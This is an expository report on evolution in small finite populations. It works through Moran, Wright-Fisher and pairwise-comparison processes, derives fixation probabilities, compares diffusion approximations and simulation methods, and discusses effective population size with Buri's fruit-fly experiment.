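# Evolution in small populations: Moran processes, fixation probabilities and the role of chance

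## What changes when a population is finite

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on how common the others are. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in biology in the 1970s, and it later spread to economics. A behaviour can spread because the individuals that have it leave more offspring, or because others see it succeed and copy it. Traulsen and Hauert (2009) point out in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that neither route requires anybody to reason about the game. The individuals may be bacteria, people or copies of an AI model.

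Much of the theory treats the population as infinitely large, which simplifies the mathematics because luck averages out and only differences in success remain. Real populations have a finite size N, which is often small, and an individual with an excellent strategy can die before anybody copies it. A model of a finite population therefore has to calculate the probability that a given type takes over.

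In this report, a variant is a heritable type, called a strategy when it is a way of playing a game. A mutant is a newly arisen variant, and the resident is the type already in the population.

### Payoffs and fitness

Suppose there are two strategies, A and B, and individuals meet in pairs. Four numbers then describe the whole game. An A-player earns a against another A-player and b against a B-player; a B-player earns c against an A-player and d against another B-player. The usual way to write this is a payoff matrix, in which each row shows what that strategy earns against each opponent. With the values a = 6, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2 it looks like this:

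| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | 6 | 1 |
| B earns | 3 | 2 |

A does very well against other A-players and badly against B-players. The payoffs have the order a > c > d > b. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) gives the same order for tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, against a strategy that always defects. We can think of the A-players as conditional cooperators and the B-players as defectors.

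An individual's payoff, π, is the average it earns against the opponents it meets, so it changes with the mix of types. Relating payoff to reproduction requires a further assumption, most commonly that fitness equals 1 − w + wπ, where w, the selection intensity, runs from 0 to 1. The game has no effect on reproduction at w = 0, and fitness equals payoff at w = 1. If an A-player earns 1 and a B-player earns 7/3, for example, the B-player is 133 per cent fitter at w = 1 but only 13 per cent fitter at w = 0.1.

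### The infinite-population baseline

The standard model of an infinite population is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. It assumes that individuals meet at random and that each type grows, per head, at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average payoff. If x is the share of A-players, the equation for two strategies is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d].

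The square bracket is the payoff difference between A and B. A spreads when this difference is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, state that writing the process this way assumes either that the population is infinitely large or that x is an average over many populations. Such an average can mislead. If 30 per cent of the populations consist entirely of A-players and the rest entirely of B-players, the average is 30 per cent A, although no single population has that mix.

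If there are no ties between payoffs, the equation has three possible outcomes. A strategy dominates if it earns more whatever the opponent does (for A this means a > c and b > d), and it then takes over from any starting mix. If each strategy does better when it is rare (a < c and b > d), the two coexist at a stable mixture. If each does better when it is common (a > c and d > b), the game is a coordination game, in which both pure populations are stable and the outcome depends on the starting mix.

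The running game is a coordination game, since 6 > 3 and 2 > 1. Its equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 1), and the bracket changes sign at

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d) = 1/4.

With 20 per cent A-players, A earns 2.0 and B earns 2.2, so A declines. With 30 per cent, A earns 2.5 and B earns 2.3, so A spreads. The threshold x*, here a quarter, is the invasion barrier, and A must start above it to succeed. A single A-player in an enormous population of B-players is far below it and must fail, so everyone keeps earning 2 when they could all earn 6. In the replicator equation, w alters only the speed of change, whereas in a finite population, as Nowak and colleagues stress, it strongly affects which strategy wins.

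### A Moran process with four individuals

The most widely used model of a finite population comes from Moran's *Random processes in genetics* (1958), which modified an earlier model by Sewall Wright so that births and deaths happen one at a time instead of a whole generation being replaced at once. Moran's model did not include games between individuals. In 2004, Nowak and colleagues added game payoffs, as did Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*.

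In each step, one individual reproduces, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness. Its offspring is an exact copy and replaces an individual picked at random from the whole population, possibly the parent, so the population size N never changes.

In a population with N = 4 and w = 1, a single A-player meets only B-players and earns 1. Each of the three B-players meets the A-player and two other B-players, and earns (3 + 2 + 2)/3 = 7/3. Total fitness is 1 + 3 × 7/3 = 8, so the A-player is the parent with probability 1/8. The number of A-players rises to two if the A-player reproduces and its offspring replaces a B-player, which has probability 1/8 × 3/4, or about 9 per cent. It falls to zero if a B-player reproduces and its offspring replaces the A-player, which has probability 7/8 × 1/4, or about 22 per cent. Most of the time, the offspring replaces a player of its own type and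 the number of A-players stays the same.

Now suppose that chance raises the number of A-players to two. Each A-player then meets one other A-player and two B-players and earns 8/3. Each B-player also earns 8/3, so the next change is equally likely to add an A-player or remove one. With three A-players, each A-player earns 13/3 and the remaining B-player earns 3, so selection favors A.

| A-players | A earns | B earns | Chance that A gains one | Chance that A loses one |
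|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7/3 | 9% | 22% |
| 2 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 13/3 | 3 | 20% | 14% |

The descendants of a single A-player, a mutant that must fail in the infinite model, take over this small population more than one time in twelve. If we ignore the steps in which nothing changes, the number of A-players rises from one to two with probability 3/10, from two to three with probability 1/2, and from three to four with probability 13/22. The probability of three rises in a row is therefore 0.089. The full fixation probability is higher because A can also take over after temporary declines, and a closed formula accounts for all these paths.

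The table also shows an effect of finite size that does not depend on chance. The two strategies break even when half of the four players are A-players, whereas in an infinite population they would break even at a quarter. This happens because nobody plays against themselves, so an A-player has one fewer A-player to meet than a B-player has. For the running game the break-even number is N/4 + 1, which is 26 in a population of 100, so the correction soon becomes small as the population grows. In small populations, though, it can reverse the direction of selection. Taylor and colleagues give an example with payoffs 3.1, 1.02, 3 and 1, in which A dominates B in an infinite population, but B is fitter at every mix when there are 21 individuals or fewer.

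Without mutation, one type always ends up with the whole population. Once the last A-player has gone, no parent can produce another, and the same holds for B. The two pure states are therefore absorbing states, which the population cannot leave once it has reached them. From every mixed state there is some chance of reaching one of them soon. In the four-player example that chance is at least 10 per cent over any two steps, so the probability that both types are still present after 100 steps is below 1 in 200. The same argument applies to larger populations, though they may take much longer. A variant reaches fixation when it has taken over the whole population, and its fixation probability, written ρ, is the probability that this happens when it starts from a single individual.

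The fixation probability of a neutral mutant, one with neither an advantage nor a disadvantage, follows from symmetry. Suppose each of N equally fit founders has its own surname, which its offspring inherit. Surnames die out one by one and never return, until only one is left. Because the founders are equally fit, each surname has the same chance of being the last, 1/N. A neutral mutant is one of these founders, so its fixation probability is 1/N. If i individuals carry the variant at the start, the probability is i/N.

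A neutral mutant's fixation probability, 1/N, is the benchmark for every other variant. For example, *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026), a simulation study of strategic behaviour in queues, counts a strategy as selected for when its fixation probability is above 1/N. The benchmark assumes that every individual's descendants are equally likely to take over the population, which equal reproduction rates alone do not guarantee. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* (2025) examines mutants that reproduce no faster than other individuals but choose whom their offspring replace. In a large population, their fixation probability is about √(2/(πN)), which at N = 100 is about 8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for an ordinary neutral mutant.

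### What the infinite model leaves out

Drift is the change in the frequency of variants caused by chance in who reproduces or whom others copy. Physicists use the same word for the systematic part of the motion, which biologists would call selection. The replicator equation does not include drift, so it leaves out three things.

In a finite population, chance can eliminate a fitter mutant that would always spread under the replicator equation, which assumes an infinite population. Consider a single mutant whose fitness is r times that of the residents. In a Moran process, the first change in its numbers is extinction with probability 1/(1 + r). This probability is 48 per cent for a mutant with a 10 per cent advantage, and still one in three for a mutant twice as fit as the residents. It doesn't depend on population size, because a new mutant always starts as one individual.

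Disadvantageous variants sometimes take over. The lone A-player above is one example, although A becomes the better strategy once it is common. Even a variant that is half as fit as the resident at every frequency has a 1/27 chance of going from one copy to fixation in a population of four without its number ever falling, and indirect routes add to that chance. For a fixed payoff matrix with d > b and a fixed w above zero, however, Nowak and colleagues note that the fixation probability ρ falls to zero as N grows, which agrees with the infinite model.

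The third thing the replicator equation omits is movement between stable states. In the running game, it predicts that a population of all A-players or all B-players will stay that way. In a finite population with occasional mutation, new A-players keep appearing among the B-players, and eventually the descendants of one take over. The population may later switch back. In a population of four, switching back is easier: a lone B-player among A-players takes over by the direct route with probability 0.14, compared with 0.089 for a lone A-player among B-players. Large populations favour A instead, because A-players need to exceed only a quarter of the population before selection favours them. A finite population therefore spends some share of its time in each state, whereas in the infinite model the state it settles in depends on where it starts.

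Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, derived the infinite model from the finite one and found that the random term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In the infinite limit, the Moran process gives a replicator equation with a modified speed. Traulsen and Hauert simulated a game in which A dominates, starting with 20 per cent A-players. Separate runs soon diverged widely in a population of 100 but stayed close together in a population of 10,000. The replicator equation thus seems a fair guide to the short-run path of a large population in which both types are already common.

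The replicator equation is a less reliable guide to where a finite population ends up. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, compared the final outcomes of the two models as N grows, with selection weakening slowly enough that it still outweighs drift. The models agree for dominance and coordination games. For two-player coexistence games, they agree only if the stable mixture is exactly half of each type. Otherwise, the finite population almost always ends up with only the type that is more common in the stable mixture, while under the replicator equation both types persist forever. In practice, this disagreement may take a very long time to show, because the average time to fixation in such games grows exponentially with N.

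Someone analysing a finite population usually starts with the payoff matrix and x*, which are easy to compute and show what the infinite model would predict. They then choose an update rule, which specifies exactly who reproduces or is imitated and who is replaced, and use it to derive the fixation probability, ρ. Next, they work out how strongly chance acts at the given population size, compare ρ with 1/N to see whether selection favours the variant (the one-third law is a shortcut for coordination games in large populations under weak selection), and settle on a defensible value or range for the selection intensity. After that, they add mutation. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) is a typical recent example. It uses an imitation rule with adjustable selection strength, computes the fixation probability of a single mutant, and makes mutation so rare that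 the population seldom holds more than two strategies at once. The analyst then adds population structure, meaning who can interact with or replace whom, and finally compares the results with experiments.

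## Choosing an update rule and computing the fixation probability

The fixation probability depends on both the payoff matrix, which determines what each individual earns, and the update rule, which determines who then replaces or imitates whom. In the running example with four individuals, a lone A-player takes over with probability 0.137, 0.104 or 0.058 under three common update rules. In a population this small, all three probabilities are below the 0.25 for a neutral mutant, but the highest is more than twice the lowest.

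### Three update rules

Suppose j of the N individuals play A. Each A-player then has payoff π_A and fitness f_A, and each B-player has payoff π_B and fitness f_B.

In the Moran process, one individual reproduces at each step and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. The number of A-players rises by one with probability T⁺(j) and falls by one with probability T⁻(j), where

T⁺(j) = [j f_A / (j f_A + (N − j) f_B)] × (N − j)/N

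T⁻(j) = [(N − j) f_B / (j f_A + (N − j) f_B)] × j/N.

In each line, the square bracket is the chance that the parent has the given type, and the last fraction is the chance that the offspring replaces an individual of the other type. The process suits populations with overlapping generations and a roughly constant size. Cells in a tissue are an example, and *Stochastic Tunneling of Two Mutations in a Population of Cancer Cells* (2013) uses the Moran process to model how mutations spread among them.

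The Wright–Fisher process replaces the whole population at once. Every member of the new generation draws its parent independently from the old one, and the parent is an A-player with probability p = j f_A / (j f_A + (N − j) f_B). The number of A-players in the new generation therefore follows a binomial distribution:

probability of k A-players = C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k individuals out of N. The count can jump by any amount. In the running game with N = 4 and fitness equal to payoff, a lone A-player has p = 1/8, so it becomes the parent of the entire next generation with probability 1/4096. The process suits annual plants and other organisms whose adults die before their young breed. Many computer simulations also work this way. García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that programmers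 know the procedure as roulette-wheel selection, and that Robert Axelrod used it in early simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 20 strategies and 50 to 150 generations.

Pairwise comparison involves no births. At each step, two random individuals meet, a focal individual and a role model, and the focal individual adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_role − π_focal))).

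This S-shaped curve is the Fermi function, which comes from statistical physics. The selection intensity β sets how steep it is. At β = 0, every decision is a coin toss. At very high β, the focal individual copies anyone who earns even slightly more and nobody who earns less. In between, people sometimes copy a role model who is doing worse than they are, and this is how drift enters. For two strategies the rule gives

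T⁺(j) = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + e^(−β(π_A − π_B))),

and T⁻(j) is the same expression with the sign in the exponent reversed. In the running game with N = 4 and β = 1, the lone A-player earns 4/3 less than the B-players. If it compares itself with one of them it switches with probability 79 per cent, and a B-player who looks at the A-player switches with probability 21 per cent.

Pairwise comparison suits social learning, in which behaviour spreads by imitation rather than through births and deaths. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), a typical application, sets β = 1, citing earlier models and experiments with people.

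The natural basis for choosing an update rule is how one type replaces another in the population being modelled. If individuals die and are replaced one at a time, the Moran process fits well. If a whole generation is replaced at once, the Wright–Fisher process is closer, and if individuals stay but switch strategies, pairwise comparison is closer. On a network, the order of birth and death can also matter.

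### Deriving the exact formula

Under the Moran process and pairwise comparison, the number of A-players changes by at most one per step. Both are therefore birth–death processes, which have an exact formula for the fixation probability. The derivation here follows Traulsen and Hauert.

Let φ(j) be the probability that A eventually takes over when there are now j A-players. At the two ends, φ(0) = 0, because no A-player is left, and φ(N) = 1, because A has already won. For any mix in between, consider the next step. It can lead to j − 1 or j + 1, or leave j as it is, and the chance of eventual takeover is the average over these possibilities:

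φ(j) = T⁻(j) φ(j − 1) + [1 − T⁻(j) − T⁺(j)] φ(j) + T⁺(j) φ(j + 1).

Subtracting φ(j) from both sides and collecting terms gives

T⁺(j) [φ(j + 1) − φ(j)] = T⁻(j) [φ(j) − φ(j − 1)].

Each square bracket is now the gain in takeover probability from having one more A-player. Write y(j) = φ(j) − φ(j − 1) for this gain, and γ(j) = T⁻(j)/T⁺(j) for the chance of losing an A-player relative to the chance of gaining one. The equation becomes

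y(j + 1) = γ(j) y(j),

so each gain equals the previous gain times a ratio that we can calculate. Since φ(0) = 0, the gain y(1) is simply φ(1), which is the fixation probability ρ. The later gains are y(2) = γ(1)ρ, y(3) = γ(1)γ(2)ρ and so on, up to y(N) = γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N − 1)ρ.

Now add up all N gains:

[φ(1) − φ(0)] + [φ(2) − φ(1)] + … + [φ(N) − φ(N − 1)].

This is a telescoping sum. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only φ(N) − φ(0) = 1 survives. Substituting the expressions for the gains gives ρ × [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N − 1)] = 1, and therefore

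ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ Π γ(j)),

where the product Π runs from j = 1 to k and the sum Σ runs from k = 1 to N − 1. With neutral variants every γ(j) equals 1, the denominator equals N, and the formula returns the neutral benchmark 1/N.

Only the ratios γ(j) enter the formula, so steps in which nothing changes do not affect the fixation probability. Some details of the update rule have no effect for the same reason. *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* (Czuppon and Traulsen, 2021) uses a Moran process in which an offspring cannot replace its own parent. This restriction multiplies both T⁺ and T⁻ by N/(N − 1), which cancels in γ(j).

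The formula also shows that a disadvantage lowers the fixation probability more when the mutant is rare than when it is common, because γ(1) appears in every product and γ(N − 1) only in the last. A strategy that does badly when rare and well when common, like A in the running example, is therefore less likely to fix than its average payoff over all mixes would suggest.

Two related quantities take little extra work to compute. If A starts with i individuals instead of one, its fixation probability is ρ times the sum of the first i terms of the denominator. The fixation probability of a single B-player among A-players is ρ times the product of all N − 1 ratios.

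### Constant fitness

The simplest application is a mutant that is r times as fit as the residents at every mix. Then γ(j) = 1/r throughout, and the denominator is the geometric series 1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N − 1). Summing it gives the formula that Taylor and colleagues use for constant selection:

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

For r = 1.1 and N = 10, the numerator is 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.0909 and the denominator is 1 − 1/1.1¹⁰ = 0.6145, so ρ = 0.148. A neutral mutant would have a fixation probability of 1/N = 0.1. A 10 per cent advantage thus raises the mutant's chances by about half, but it still dies out 85 per cent of the time. In a very large population, the denominator approaches 1 and ρ approaches 1 − 1/r, which is 0.091 here. For a small advantage s = r − 1, this limit is close to s.

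Pairwise comparison gives the same formula when one strategy's payoff exceeds the other's by a constant amount v, whatever the mix of strategies in the population. Traulsen and Hauert show that this lead is then equivalent to a relative fitness of r = e^(βv).

### The running game by hand

With N = 4, the formula uses only three ratios γ(j). In the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, γ(j) = π_B/π_A. Under pairwise comparison, γ(j) = e^(−β(π_A − π_B)), and the table uses β = 1.

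| A-players | A earns | B earns | γ, Moran | γ, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7/3 | 7/3 = 2.333 | e^(4/3) = 3.794 |
| 2 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 13/3 | 3 | 9/13 = 0.692 | e^(−4/3) = 0.264 |

For the Moran process, the denominator is 1 + 2.333 + 2.333 × 1 + 2.333 × 1 × 0.692 = 7.282, so ρ = 0.137. Just under two-thirds of this comes from three rises in a row, which have probability 0.089, and the rest from paths with temporary declines. For pairwise comparison, the denominator is 1 + 3.794 + 3.794 + 1 = 9.587, so ρ = 0.104.

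The results differ because this Moran process compares payoffs by their ratio, while pairwise comparison uses their difference. With one A-player present, the B-players' payoff exceeds the A-player's by 4/3, and with three A-players present, the A-players have the same advantage. Under pairwise comparison these advantages cancel exactly, so a lone B-player among A-players also has a fixation probability of 0.104. In the Moran process, the same difference matters more when payoffs are low. It makes the B-players 2.33 times as fit when there is one A-player, but the A-players only 1.44 times as fit when there are three. A lone B-player's fixation probability is therefore 0.222, compared with 0.137 for a lone A-player.

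The two rules also respond differently to changes in the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff does not change the result for pairwise comparison, but it raises the Moran result from 0.137 to 0.235 because the ratios between payoffs are now close to 1. Doubling every payoff lowers the pairwise comparison result from 0.104 to 0.032 and does not affect the Moran result. Anyone applying these rules therefore has to know what the payoffs measure. Counts of surviving offspring have a natural zero, so their ratios are meaningful. A satisfaction score usually has no natural zero, so a result that changes when 10 is added to every score is hard to defend.

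The two rules give different results because they turn payoffs into fitness differently, not because one uses birth and the other imitation. *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses a Moran process in which fitness is e^(βπ) instead of π. This process has the same ratio γ(j) as pairwise comparison, and therefore the same fixation probabilities, although the two processes need different numbers of steps. The shape of the function that turns payoffs into fitness stops mattering when selection is weak. At w = 0.1 and β = 0.1, both rules give 0.233.

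### Wright–Fisher and the diffusion approximation

The derivation above does not work for the Wright–Fisher process. The number of A-players can jump from any value to any other in one generation, so the equation for φ(j) contains all the other unknowns, not just its two neighbours. The gains can no longer be derived from one another, and no exact general formula for the fixation probability is known. For a small population, the equations are still easy to solve numerically. The running game with N = 4 and fitness equal to payoff has three unknowns, φ(1), φ(2) and φ(3), and solving for them gives ρ = 0.058, less than half the Moran value.

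For large populations, the usual tool is the diffusion approximation. It treats the share of A-players, x, as a continuous quantity that moves under a systematic push and random jolts. The calculation needs the average change in x per unit of time, m(x), and the variance of that change, v(x). The probability of takeover from a starting share x is then

φ(x) = S(x)/S(1), with S(x) = ∫₀ˣ exp(−2 ∫₀ʸ m(z)/v(z) dz) dy.

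The formula depends on m and v only through their ratio, the strength of the push relative to the noise. This explains why Wright–Fisher and Moran give different answers for the same mutant. Suppose the mutant has a small constant advantage s. Both processes raise its share by about s x(1 − x) per generation. In the Wright–Fisher process, the variance of the share over one generation is x(1 − x)/N. A generation in the Moran process consists of N steps, each of which changes the number of A-players by one with probability about 2x(1 − x). The variances of these steps add up to 2x(1 − x)/N, twice the Wright–Fisher variance.

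Czuppon and Traulsen trace this factor of two to how the processes sample individuals. A Wright–Fisher parent has one chance to reproduce, while a Moran individual may die at once or survive through many births, so chance affects its lifespan as well as its reproduction. In a population of 100 with 50 A-players, chance typically changes the number of A-players over one generation by 5 under Wright–Fisher and by about 7 under Moran.

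With these values the ratio 2m/v is constant, equal to 2Ns for Wright–Fisher and Ns for Moran, and the integrals are easy to solve. For a single mutant, which starts at x = 1/N, they give

Wright–Fisher: ρ ≈ (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Moran: ρ ≈ (1 − e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−Ns)).

If s is small but Ns is large, the denominators are close to 1, and the formulas reduce to about 2s for Wright–Fisher and s for Moran. A mutant with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of taking over a large Wright–Fisher population, compared with about 1 per cent in a Moran population. The weaker noise under Wright–Fisher also makes fixation less likely for mutants that start at a disadvantage, which is why the lone A-player does worse there.

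The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived the value 2s in the 1920s by another method, which Bürger (2026) extends in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*. While a mutant is rare, its descendants hardly compete with one another, so each can be treated as leaving an independent, Poisson-distributed number of offspring with mean 1 + s. Let S be the probability that the mutant's line survives. The line dies out if the lines of all its offspring die out, which for a Poisson distribution means 1 − S = e^(−(1 + s)S). Expanding the exponential for small s and S gives S ≈ 2s.

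These approximations are good for small advantages, but their error grows with the advantage. For a Wright–Fisher population of 1,000 and s = 0.1, Haldane's rule gives 0.2 and the diffusion formula gives 0.1813. Both are slightly too high, since solving the survival equation 1 − S = e^(−1.1S) numerically gives 0.176. For a Moran population of 10 with the same advantage, diffusion gives 0.151 and the exact formula gives 0.148. For a mutant twice as fit as the residents in a large Moran population, diffusion gives 0.63, but the exact answer is 0.5.

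*Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* (2023) applies the Wright–Fisher formula at every population size and fitness difference, while acknowledging that it is rigorous only for large populations and weak selection. This is reasonable for comparing broad patterns. But there is little reason to accept the error when calculating a particular fixation probability in a small population, because the exact equations take little computation to solve.

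### Solving exactly, solving linear equations or simulating

The exact formula is the best choice when there are two strategies and the update rule changes one individual at a time. It works for any selection intensity, and a short program can evaluate it. The program multiplies the ratios γ(1), γ(2) and so on into a running product, adds each new product to a total that starts at 1, and takes the reciprocal of the final total. Hindersin and colleagues warn against recomputing every product from scratch. For N = 1,000, recomputing would take 499,500 evaluations of γ instead of 999.

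Strong selection can make the products of ratios too large for the computer. Hindersin and colleagues give an example with payoffs 1, 2, 3 and 4, N = 20 and β = 100, in which a single ratio is about 10^84. The product of four such ratios exceeds the largest number that standard double-precision arithmetic can hold, about 10^308. Working with logarithms avoids the problem, and is especially convenient when fitness is exponential in payoff, because the product of ratios becomes a sum of payoff differences.

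When the count can change by more than one in a single step, or when there are three or more strategies, we can find the fixation probabilities by solving a system of linear equations. Each mixed state has one equation, which expresses its fixation probability as an average over the states that can follow. Wang, Fu and colleagues do this for a Moran process in *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations*. Once one of the three strategies has died out, the two-strategy formula gives the fixation probabilities, so the only unknowns are for states where all three are present. There are (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 of these, or 1,176 for the populations of 50 in their examples.

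A third strategy also makes the fixation probability harder to interpret, because a mutant A may enter a population that already contains both B and C, and its chances depend on their proportions. Wang and colleagues found cases where this probability was above 1/N for some proportions and below it for others. They also found that it did not always rise or fall steadily as B became more common, so checking only the two extremes, all B and all C, can miss the best or worst case for A.

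The computing time for this method depends on how many states there are and how they connect. In a two-strategy birth–death process, each equation involves only neighbouring states, and the time grows in proportion to N. In the Wright–Fisher process, every state connects to every other, and the time typically grows with the cube of N. On a network, the model may have to track which individual holds which strategy, which gives up to 2^N states, or more than a million for 20 individuals.

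Simulation is the remaining option when there are too many states or when payoffs have no formula. Payoffs have no formula in the queueing study *Discrete Event Population Updates*, where customers' waiting times under a given mix of strategies can be found only by simulating the queue. The usual method runs a new batch of queue simulations for every mix the population passes through. The study instead lets the population evolve during one long simulation and reaches comparable precision tens of times faster.

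To estimate a fixation probability by simulation, one starts many runs with a single mutant and counts the share that end in takeover. Hindersin and colleagues derive the number of runs from Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. For the estimate to be off by ε or more with a probability of at most δ, it is enough that the number of runs k satisfies

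k > ρ(1 − ρ)/(δε²).

Since ρ is unknown at the start, Hindersin and colleagues begin with about 100 runs, insert the resulting estimate into the rule, and continue until k is large enough. Estimating the Moran result for the running game, 0.137, to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence requires about 23,700 runs under this rule. They note that the bound is very conservative, and the ordinary normal approximation requires only about 4,600 runs.

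The tolerance ε is an absolute error, which matters when the probability is small. For a mutant with ρ near 0.01 in a population of 100, an error of 0.01 would make the estimate useless for comparing with the neutral benchmark. Getting within 0.001 takes about 38,000 runs even with the normal approximation.

The required number of runs does not depend on population size, but the length of each run does. In coexistence games, a single run can last so long that the program needs a cut-off. The program can save time by skipping the steps in which nothing changes. In the Moran example, these make up 69 per cent of all steps when there is one A-player among four. Each change adds an A-player with probability f_A/(f_A + f_B), so the program can draw the outcome directly.

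García and van Veelen avoid the Moran process in simulations altogether. Individuals in their model play a new set of repeated games before each update, which the researchers consider "prohibitively inefficient" for a single replacement. They use Wright–Fisher instead because they say the two processes differ only in speed. That claim is too strong in general, given the results of 0.058 and 0.137 for the same game. It matters less in their own study, which looks for recurring cycles of cooperation and defection and does not estimate a particular fixation probability.

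### Common errors

Negative fitness is the easiest error to detect, because it produces impossible probabilities. Suppose we subtract 2 from every payoff in the running game. A lone A-player then earns −1, and its fitness, 1 − w + wπ, becomes 1 − 2w, which is positive only if w is below 1/2. Modellers can keep w small enough, or define fitness as e^(βπ), which is always positive. The queueing study uses the exponential form to turn waiting costs into fitness. However, switching to this form also changes how strongly payoff differences affect fitness.

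Counting self-interaction is harder to notice. It happens when a program computes average payoffs from the shares j/N and (N − j)/N, as the replicator equation does, and so lets each individual play against itself. The correct averages for N individuals are

π_A = [(j − 1)a + (N − j)b]/(N − 1)

π_B = [jc + (N − j − 1)d]/(N − 1).

For the running game with N = 4, the mistake gives the lone A-player a payoff of 2.25 instead of 1, because the calculation includes an interaction with another cooperator who doesn't exist. This raises the Moran fixation probability from 0.137 to 0.320. The neutral benchmark is 0.25, so the error reverses the conclusion about whether selection favours A.

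Confusing time steps with generations gives wrong durations. A Moran step replaces one individual, so a generation takes N steps. According to Traulsen and Hauert's formula for fixation times, a neutral mutant that takes over needs N(N − 1) steps on average. For N = 100, that is 9,900 steps, or 99 generations. In a Wright–Fisher population of the same size, it takes about 200 generations because the noise is half as strong. The cancer-cell study uses Wright–Fisher simulations as a faster substitute for Moran ones, since a Moran generation takes on the order of N random steps, while the number of random draws in a Wright–Fisher generation depends only on the number of cell types present. Such a substitution leaves a neutral mutant's fixation probability at 1/N, but the time scale needs converting.

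## Measuring how strongly chance acts, and how often it fixes a worse variant

Chance moves the share of A-players further in a Moran population of 100 individuals than in a Wright–Fisher population of the same size. Biologists compare the strength of drift in such populations using the effective population size, Ne. This is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. The idealised population is normally a Wright–Fisher population of constant size, without selection.

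The concept of effective population size comes from Wright's *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931). Wright did not expect real populations to match an idealized population. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) quotes his remark that parents differ greatly in how many surviving offspring they leave, which tends to "reduce the effective N far below the actual number of parents".

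### Effective size as a rate of loss

Drift removes diversity, and the speed of this loss gives a way to measure Ne. Let H be the probability that two randomly chosen individuals carry different variants. In a Wright–Fisher population of N, two members of the new generation have the same parent with probability 1/N, and then they carry the same variant. Otherwise they have different parents, who differ with probability H. Therefore

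H′ = (1 − 1/N) H,

and after t generations H has shrunk to (1 − 1/N)^t of its starting value. A population of 100 loses 1 per cent of its diversity per generation and half of it in 69 generations. If a real population loses 1 per cent per generation through drift, its effective size is 100, whatever its headcount.

In the Moran process, each step lowers H by a fraction 2/N², so a generation of N steps lowers it by about 2/N. A Moran population of 100 therefore has an effective size of 50.

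Animals and most plants are diploid, meaning they carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. A population of N diploid individuals has 2N copies of each gene, so it loses diversity at a rate of 1/(2N) per generation. If the gene has two versions, or alleles, H is the share of heterozygotes (individuals whose two copies differ) that random mating would produce. Biologists still express Ne as a number of individuals, so an effective size of 100 means a loss of diversity of 1 per cent per generation in a haploid population, whose members carry one copy of each gene, and 0.5 per cent in a diploid one.

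### Buri's fruit flies

Peter Buri, a student of Wright's, measured this loss in an experiment published in 1956. Stratton (2008) describes the design in *Genetics of Small Populations*. Buri set up 107 populations of fruit flies, each with eight males and eight females, all heterozygous for an eye-colour gene with the alleles bw and bw75. Flies with two bw copies had white eyes, flies with two bw75 copies had bright red eyes and heterozygotes had light orange eyes, so Buri could count the alleles from eye colour. In each generation he collected the first eight males and the first eight females, recorded their eye colours and used these flies as the next parents. To check that neither allele had an advantage, he also kept populations of 1,000 to 2,000 flies for several weeks, and found no systematic change in allele frequencies.

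Each small population started with 16 copies of bw75 out of 32. After one generation, the number already ranged from 7 to 22. By generation 10, some populations had lost bw75 and others had lost bw, and by generation 19 many more had only one allele left. The share of heterozygotes, averaged over all populations, fell faster than the formula predicts for 16 flies:

| Generation | Heterozygotes observed | Expected if Ne = 16 | Expected if Ne = 9.2 |
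|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.514 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.348 | 0.376 | 0.302 |
| 19 | 0.183 | 0.282 | 0.183 |

Stratton obtains 9.2 by solving 0.183 = 0.5 × (1 − 1/(2Ne))^18 for Ne. The populations lost diversity as if each had held about nine flies instead of 16. By the diffusion approximation, about half of the 107 populations should have fixed one allele or the other by generation 19 if Ne was 9.2, but only about a fifth if Ne was 16.

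The figure of 9.2 is less certain than it looks because it depends only on the last generation and an assumed starting value. The same calculation over the first nine generations of loss gives 12.7. Buri also ran a second series, of 105 populations (University of Mainz, 2013). *How Drift Affects Heterozygosity* (Rogers, 2024) fits the first series with 18 effective gene copies and the second with 23, or 9 and 11.5 flies. The estimated effective size is therefore well below the headcount in both series, even though Buri kept the headcount constant throughout.

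### Why the headcount misleads

One possible cause is an unequal number of males and females. Half of all gene copies come from fathers and half from mothers, so the rarer sex limits diversity. With M breeding males and F breeding females,

Ne ≈ 4MF/(M + F).

If one male fathers all the offspring of 1,000 females, Ne is just under 4. Elephant seals come close to this pattern, according to Brown University. But Buri's populations had eight flies of each sex, for which the formula gives 16, so something other than the sex ratio must explain the shortfall.

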